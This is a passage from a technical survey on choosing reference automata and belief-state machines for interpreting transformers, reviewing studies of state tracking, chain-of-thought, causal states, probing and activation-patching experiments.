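The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm. They caution that a model implementing an algorithm must show that algorithm's patterns, but that showing them does not prove the model follows the algorithm in every detail.

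The parity of an order is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce it from ABC. ABC, BCA and CAB are even, and BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. A two-state machine can track parity, because an odd rearrangement always changes it and an even one never does. The machine's transitions are consistent, but it is coarser than one that tracks the order itself, because each of its states covers three orders.

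The parity-associative models computed this coarser machine's state in their early layers and the rest of the state in later layers. Around the second layer, a linear probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third, equivalent to knowing the parity and guessing among the three orders that share it. Near the final layer of the three-object models, the six states formed a triangular prism, with one direction for parity and two for a three-valued remainder, which together distinguish all six states. Testing an early layer against the six-state machine would show the orders merged in threes, and this result would be accurate for that layer even though the model's final answers are correct.

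Patching results depended on which pairs of sequences the researchers compared. When the original and altered answers had the same parity, both groups of models showed the same doubling pattern. When the parities differed, restoring a prefix in the middle layers of a parity-associative model could recover the remainder but left the parity wrong. An average over all pairs would hide this difference, so results for the two kinds of pair should be recorded separately.

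Other measurements support the split. A parity head is an attention head that favours odd moves. The strongest one in a three-object parity-associative model favoured them significantly at 90.1% of the sequence lengths examined, while no head in the comparable associative model exceeded 3.3%. In associative models, a linear probe found parity only at the final layer or not at all, although the full state determines parity.

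How often each algorithm appeared depended mainly on architecture and initialization:

- GPT-2 models split roughly evenly, whether or not they were pretrained.
- Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm after pretraining and towards the parity-associative one when trained from scratch.
- Size made little difference, but changing only the order of the training data could change the algorithm.

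To calculate these frequencies, Li and colleagues classified models by how their accuracy varied with length after 10,000 training steps, which is a less direct criterion than patching. They could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Training first on parity led to the parity-associative algorithm, even in pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Training first on artificial documents with recurring topics always led models without other pretraining to the associative algorithm.

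The algorithm a model learns affects the sequence lengths it can handle. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed sharply, though associative models generally failed at greater lengths. Parity-associative models still got the parity of the answer right at lengths where they got the exact order wrong, so at those lengths the parity machine is the better reference even for the output.

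### When the model writes its state down

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Yifan Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-like transformers to read a sequence of moves and then write the state after each one. In the running example, the model would read the prompt 10111 and then write the remainders 1, 1, 2, 3, 0.

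When a model writes down its state at each step, a long computation becomes a series of single transitions. To write the fourth remainder, the model needs only the third remainder and the fourth input symbol. The keys and values still hold the whole prefix, but the model can ignore the input symbols it has already processed, because one written symbol, the latest remainder, carries everything relevant about them. The model still needs the remaining input and its place in it.

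Zhang and colleagues used three groups, which are sets of moves that can be combined and undone. Each has 60 elements, and so 60 states:

- Z₆₀ is addition mod 60, a larger version of the four-state counter.
- A₄ × Z₅ combines the even rearrangements of four objects with a count mod 5.
- A₅ contains the even rearrangements of five objects, and is the hardest of the three in theory.

To find where the transition happens, they replaced the activations of individual components with those from a prompt that leads to a different state. The components that mattered most were the first feed-forward layer at the position of the next move and the late feed-forward layers at the last written state. Attention heads moved information from the move's position to the state's position. The last feed-forward layer accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

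There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of previous state and move, and 60 of them lead to each new state. Zhang and colleagues found that many neurons were active mainly on the combinations that lead to one state. They assigned 90.0% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer to a state in this way, 79.6% in the layer before it and 38.7% in the one before that. About 15.5% of the last layer's neurons matched their state's combinations perfectly.

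Compression and distinction, which here measure the overlap between sets of active neurons, were both close to 1 on average at every step. These scores fit a machine with one state per group element. However, neurons that only promote the right output symbol would produce the same scores, because in this task the state is also the next symbol the model has to write.

Changing the written text gives stronger evidence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced an earlier state with a false one, the model's next prediction was still almost always correct, but accuracy fell to 0.017 when they falsified the last written state. This is close to the zero accuracy expected from the automaton, because in a group, a false previous state followed by the same move always leads to a false next state. An interchange test would also check that the model writes the particular wrong state that follows from the false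 one.

Training can remove this dependence. After training on examples with a false last state, the model was right 89.6% of the time despite the error. Probes suggested that it recovered the true previous state from activations at the earlier step. The last written symbol was then no longer enough to predict the model's behaviour. In another experiment, the training examples skipped some steps, and probes could decode the next three states from the last position, which therefore contained more than the automaton's current state.

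The learned machine also became less accurate on sequences longer than those in training. The model was trained on sequences of up to 20 moves, and its accuracy was 98.3% at 21 moves, 52.7% at 23 and 0% at 30, while an LSTM stayed at 100%. This may be because the written state does not record how far the model has read, so the model may fail to find the next move on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe changes in neuron activity near the end of these sequences but do not establish the cause.

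### States that mix at a single position

Without written states, the automaton's structure affects what a transformer can keep track of. For the class of transformers that Henry and colleagues' later theorem covers, which have no positional encodings, Li and Cotterell prove that the recognizable languages are exactly those whose minimal automaton never returns to a state it has left. They then trained such transformers to predict the next symbol in three languages, here described in words:

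| Language | Rule | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDP-1 | no b₀ before the first a, no b₁ after it | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| LDP-2 | a similar rule with two successive turning points | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| RDP-1 | no b₀ before the last a, no b₁ after it | 98.3% | 73.6% |

The automata have two, three and three states, not counting a rejecting state, so the number of states alone does not distinguish the third language from the second. RDP-1 is difficult because a later symbol can change which a is the last. After an a, the string could end and b₀ is allowed. If b₁ follows, that a cannot have been the last one, so the automaton returns to its starting state, where b₀ is forbidden. Another a takes it back to the state where b₀ is allowed. Until b₀ occurs, the model has to remember whether a or b₁ came more recently.

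Li and Cotterell concatenated the outputs of all layers at the latest position and trained a linear classifier on the result to predict the automaton's state. The states were separable for LDP-1 and LDP-2 but intermixed for RDP-1. The classifier first reduced the vector to two dimensions for plotting, which might have hidden some distinctions. However, a nonlinear probe did not reach perfect accuracy on RDP-1 either.

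This agrees with the theory and with the model's errors, but it does not show that the complete state merged anything, because the probe read every layer at only one position and not the keys and values at earlier positions. The accuracy measure also counted any predicted symbol with non-zero probability under the automaton as correct, so 98.3% accuracy is compatible with substantial errors in tracking the state.

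### When the minimal automaton is too large

Some transformers recognize languages whose minimal automata are too large to write down. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that the smallest automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Their transformers use unique hard attention, in which each position attends to exactly one position.

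The construction begins with strings of numbered blocks, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111. The transformer uses attention to compare each block with the previous one and check that the number has increased by one. With N-bit numbers, the shortest accepted string has 2ᴺ blocks, but the transformer's description grows only polynomially with N. The full proof arranges such blocks in rows, each containing a binary number with 2ᴺ digits. Attention compares each digit with the digit in the same column of the previous row. This lets the transformer check a count from 0 to the largest number with 2ᴺ binary digits, and every accepted string has more than 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols.

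If an automaton with k states accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer than k symbols, because removing the part of a run between two visits to the same state leaves a valid run. The automaton for this language therefore needs more than 2 to the power 2ᴺ states. For N = 5 that is over 4 billion, and for N = 6 about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that deciding whether two such transformers recognize the same language is EXPSPACE-complete, so there is no efficient general method.

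This is a worst case, and the language in the running example still needs only four states. The proof does not establish how large the gap is for the softmax attention used in practice. But it shows that not every test can start with partition refinement, because there may be no way to list the states it should merge.

A researcher often doesn't need the list. A swap needs only two prefixes, a suffix and the correct verdicts on the spliced strings, and a short program may supply all of these. For the large counter, a researcher could test a single digit or the comparison between two rows. Such a test checks only part of the machine, so a high score would not show that the transformer implements all of it.

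### State tracking in current models

In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench, which tests models on four kinds of changing variables. Its samples contain between 8 and 64,000 assignments.

| Level | Kind of assignment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | a value that never changes | let x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | a new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 |
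| Soluble | the new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 |
| General finite | variables exchange values | swap x and y |

The four-state counter belongs to the soluble level because each 1 adds to the existing count, and rearranging five objects belongs to the most general level. The paper proves that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, an idealized transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve exactly the finite-state problems at or below the soluble level. So whether the four-state counter can serve as a reference at all input lengths depends on the precision the theory assumes.

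Trained models fell short of that ideal. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained directly on 8 to 256 assignments, learned r-trivial and aperiodic problems at those lengths. Their accuracy held up to roughly ten times the training length with rotary encodings, but declined as soon as sequences exceeded the training length without positional encodings. They did not fully learn general finite problems even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, generalized to the longest sequences on the first three levels and partially on the fourth.

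Two open pretrained models with 7 billion parameters each scored only about 90% on aperiodic problems and performed at chance on general finite problems at every length. Models also did much worse on the same sequence written as a list of spreadsheet changes than in the format of an existing long-context benchmark.

On StateBench, four commercial models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but on soluble and general finite problems they fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. StateBench measures only answers, so these results do not show where the models store their state or which algorithm they use. They do limit the choice of reference automaton, because a model does not implement the minimal automaton for a task at input lengths where it answers at chance. If a swap test finds the right state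 on short inputs, that result cannot be extended to long inputs without checking the answers again.

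## Reference machines for networks that predict probabilities

A language model normally gives a probability for each next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a string. Much of the theory of choosing a reference machine still applies. Two prefixes count as equivalent if each continuation has the same probability after one as after the other. The main difference is size, because a machine can need infinitely many states to predict a source that has only two hidden states.

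### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, call the equivalence classes causal states. In symbols,

u ~ v exactly when P(w | u) = P(w | v) for every continuation w,

where P(w | u) is the probability that w comes next after u. This is the Myhill–Nerode equivalence with probabilities in place of verdicts. Shalizi and Crutchfield define it for infinitely long pasts and assume that the source's statistics do not change over time, but the idea is the same for finite prefixes.

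Suppose a source produces 0s and 1s one at a time. The next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.8 if the number of 1s so far is divisible by 4, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. The table gives the probabilities of three continuations from each state of the four-state counter.

| State | 1 | 11 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| q1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| q2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
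| q3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

No two rows are the same, so this source has four causal states, which match the counter's states. The next symbol alone would not separate q1, q2 and q3. If a 1 had probability 0.5 in every state, the strings would be sequences of fair coin tosses, and the source would have only one causal state. A network would not need to count to predict such strings, whatever language the researcher had in mind.

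### The refinement result

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are the coarsest states that predict as well as the whole past does. Any other set of states that predicts equally well must refine them, except on pasts with a total probability of zero. Each of those states therefore maps to one causal state, just as the state map sends each state of a correct network to one state of the minimal automaton. For example, an eight-state counter can predict the source above perfectly by assigning a probability of 0.8 to a 1 in r0 and r4 and 0.5 in the other states. Its map onto the causal states again takes each state's number mod 4.

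The proof compares uncertainties. A state that contains prefixes from two causal states can give only one distribution for both, and the best choice is the weighted average of the two causal states' distributions. This weighted average is more uncertain than the two distributions are on average. If a machine merges q0 with q2 and the two are equally frequent, it has to predict a 1 with probability 0.65, which raises the uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.86 bits to 0.93. Merging q1 with q2 doesn't worsen predictions of the next one or two symbols, but it does worsen predictions of the next three, so the theorem has to require equally good predictions at every length.

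The theorem for recognizers has no exception like the one for pasts of probability zero, because a recognizer has to be right on every string. Those pasts are like the don't-care strings. They never occur, so handling them wrongly doesn't affect a predictor's performance.

Merged states are also harder to notice in a predictor than in a recognizer. A recognizer that merges two classes misclassifies some string, but a predictor that does so only gives somewhat wrong probabilities, which may not look like a mistake on any single output. Tests therefore often measure the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the correct one, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ. A trained network's probabilities are never exactly right, so grouping prefixes by its exact outputs would give nearly every prefix its own class. The researcher must either take the causal states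 from the source or decide how large a difference to ignore.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random among a set of states and produces a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. Here is a model with two states, A and B:

- From A, it always produces a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with probability ½ each.
- From B, it produces a 1 and stays in B, or produces a 0 and returns to A, with probability ½ each.

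After a 0, the model is certainly in A. After 01, it is equally likely to be in A or B, and no observer can tell which from the symbols. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. With two hidden states, it can be described by one number, the probability b of being in B. The next symbol is a 1 with probability 1 − b/2, and the probability that the model produces a 1 and ends in B is always ½. By Bayes' rule, a 1 therefore changes b to ½ ÷ (1 − b/2) = 1/(2 − b), and a 0 resets b to 0.

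| 1s since the last 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| Probability that the next symbol is 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 | 9/20 |

The values never repeat before the next 0, and each gives a different prediction, so this source has infinitely many causal states, as *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) notes. The two hidden states are too coarse to serve as the reference. The prefix 01 leaves the model sometimes in A and sometimes in B, so no function of that prefix can return the hidden state. A network that stored only the likelier hidden state would also predict badly, because it would treat two 1s and nine 1s alike.

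Belief states form a deterministic machine, because the current belief and the next symbol determine the next belief. A nondeterministic automaton can be made deterministic in a similar way, by tracking the set of states it could be in. A finite automaton has only finitely many such sets, but there can be infinitely many beliefs. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, give a nondeterministic automaton with probabilities that has no finite deterministic equivalent.

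According to *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020), the problem does not arise if the hidden state and the symbol always determine the next hidden state, as they do in the counting source. Otherwise, the set of beliefs is typically infinite.

A finite reference machine can still approximate the correct probabilities. In the two-state example, a researcher could treat all runs of nine or more 1s as one state and predict a 0 there with probability ½. That prediction is off by at most 0.05, and only about 2% of runs get that long.

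An interchange test against this machine would use 01 and 1101 as a same-state pair, because both have one 1 since the last 0. The prefixes 0111 and 01111 would be a different-state pair. Swapping between them should change the probability of a 0 only from 3/8 to 2/5, so the test must compare probabilities, not just the most likely symbol.

Belief states can also be finer than causal states. Suppose a model with two hidden states outputs a fair coin toss at every step, moving to one state on heads and to the other on tails. The belief state depends on the last toss, but the last toss doesn't help predict the next one, so there is only one causal state. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) describes an extreme case, a model that also outputs fair coin tosses but has uncountably many belief states.

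### Belief states in a transformer's activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and reported belief states in the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. One of these hidden Markov models, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. Linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs reproduced this fractal. The fractal became sharper over training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle.

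For Mess3, the belief and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so the result could simply reflect the network's output. Other sources separate the two. One repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who does not know where the pattern started will expect 0 and 1 equally in three different situations:

| Symbols seen | Belief about what comes next in the pattern | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after next is 0 |
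|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1 or random, ⅓ each | ½ | ½ |
| 10 | 0 or 1, ½ each | ½ | ¼ |
| 01 | certainly random | ½ | 1 |

A network that merged these beliefs would predict the next symbol just as well but would make errors on the one after. Shai and colleagues tested for such merging with a source that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This source has 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations of the beliefs closely matched distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

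No single layer contained these beliefs in linear form, so finding them required joining the residual streams of all layers. The final layer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next symbol, so a researcher who tested only that layer would have wrongly concluded that the network did not track those distinctions.

The experiments did not intervene on the network, so they did not test whether it uses the beliefs or updates them by Bayes' rule. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) intervened on the original Mess3 transformer. They fitted one probe by ordinary regression and another by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and used each to push the network towards a chosen belief.

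| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.004 | 0.00195 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.003 | 0.00188 |

The ordinary probe read beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but shifting activations along the ordinary probe's directions had almost no effect. Ordinary regression divides a direction's covariance with the belief by the direction's variance, so it can give a huge weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary. One such direction held over 91% of the probe's squared weight. The ordinary probe, which was the kind used originally, therefore found a site that the network does not use, although a usable site existed. Mess3's beliefs and next-symbol probabilities can be computed from each other, so even the successful interventions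 show control only over the next prediction, not over the belief itself.

### Representations with fewer dimensions

Later work found that networks can represent beliefs more compactly than the usual hidden Markov model suggests. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) used sources that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, needs only one quantum bit of memory. An ordinary computer or a neural network can simulate that bit with a short vector of numbers, so the result involves no quantum hardware. Another source, the Moon process, needs a three-dimensional vector that fits neither classical nor quantum rules.

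Transformers and LSTMs learned to predict these sources, and their activations mapped linearly onto the short vectors. Angles between the mapped vectors matched the theory with R² between 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for classical approximations that use the last three symbols. Randomly initialized networks fit poorly.

This does not contradict the refinement result. These sources have no finite hidden Markov model, so they must have infinitely many causal states, since a finite set of causal states would be such a model. The network uses fewer dimensions without reducing the number of states, much as two coordinates are enough to describe the infinitely many points on a circle.

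Dimensions can also be saved when a source has several parts. For example, the probabilities for two independent dice fit in two lists of six numbers instead of a table of 36. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same kind of split works for agents that react to each other's outputs, if their starting states are independent and the observer sees all the outputs. In one task with three agents, the separate beliefs take 24 dimensions in total, compared with 728 for the joint belief. The number of dimensions that trained transformers used was within one of the number for the separate beliefs.

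In another task, they replaced the belief about one agent and left the belief about the other unchanged. The output moved about 98% of the way from its original value to the prediction that Bayes' rule gives, although some of the other sources they tried were harder to steer. Hiding one agent's outputs increased the required representation from 8 dimensions to about 22 in theory, because the observer could no longer track the agents separately. The reference machine therefore depends on what the network observes as well as on the source.

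### Pretrained language models

Language models can also learn a hidden Markov model from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Late in the prompt, linear probes recovered the beliefs from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-symbol probabilities or their logarithms did, so the output alone could not explain the result.

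Replacing the beliefs at the last ten positions with a new belief moved the models' predictions to those of the new belief, while replacing them with a random belief did not. But Balcells and colleagues leave open whether information about symbols beyond the next one influences later predictions. This matters for causal states, which concern all future symbols.

In some models, interventions do not affect even the next symbol. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe read the belief well from OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, but interventions failed even when they replaced the full residual-stream vector. That vector is only part of a transformer's state, so the model may have used information stored elsewhere.

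### Markovian Circuit Tracing

All these studies compare networks against a continuous range of beliefs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) instead tests whether a few discrete states are a good enough description. X has since replaced the experiments in the first version (May 2026) and added controls. The source has four hidden states and six symbols. Its transition probabilities stay the same across conditions, but how much the symbols reveal about the hidden state varies. Under easy observability, three of the four states each produce one symbol at least 72% of the time. Under hard observability, no state produces any symbol more than 25% of the time.

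X trained five two-layer transformers at each level, sorted their activations into four clusters, and matched the clusters to the hidden states. It then built a transition table by counting how often one cluster followed another, and compared this table with the true one using KL divergence. As controls, X repeated the procedure on untrained transformers and on random state labels.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
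|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Change in output, swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change in output, swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Best possible guess of the hidden state | 55.7% | 51.7% | 38.0% |

The last row shows how often an ideal observer could identify the hidden state from the earlier symbols. Even under easy observability, the observer would be wrong nearly half the time, so a perfect predictor need not have four clean clusters.

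The easy result is not strong evidence that the transformers learned the source's state machine, even though it looks strong when compared only with random labels. Untrained networks had almost the same error, and the difference of 0.006 is well within chance. This is probably because the latest symbol reveals much of the hidden state, and an untrained transformer already passes that symbol on. The probes for the beliefs are not strong evidence either, because they did about equally well on trained and untrained activations. The last four symbols alone did slightly better than the activations under easy observability and clearly better at the other two levels.

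Under medium observability, training lowered the transition error by 0.05, with a reduction in all five runs. Here the networks learned something about the dynamics, but the gain is only about a third of the gap between trained networks and random labels, and untrained networks already account for the rest. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) found a similarly modest margin with an eight-state variable hidden in ordinary-looking text. A control model that had seen the eight states just as often scored only about 0.08 lower in R² than the model that had learned how one state leads to the next.

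The hard case is weak evidence about what transformers learn. X stopped training once a model's loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the optimum (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But with these probabilities, knowing the hidden state exactly would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats over always giving the symbols' overall frequencies, so a model that ignored the past would have met the threshold. The ideal observer also has little information to use, since always naming the most common hidden state is already right about 37% of the time.

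Under easy and medium observability, the swaps give causal evidence that the difference between clusters affects the output. They do not show that the network remembers a state, because activations from different clusters will often follow different symbols, and a network that used only the latest symbol could produce the same pattern. A stricter test would swap activations between sequences that end in the same few symbols but imply different beliefs, and would repeat the swaps on an untrained network.
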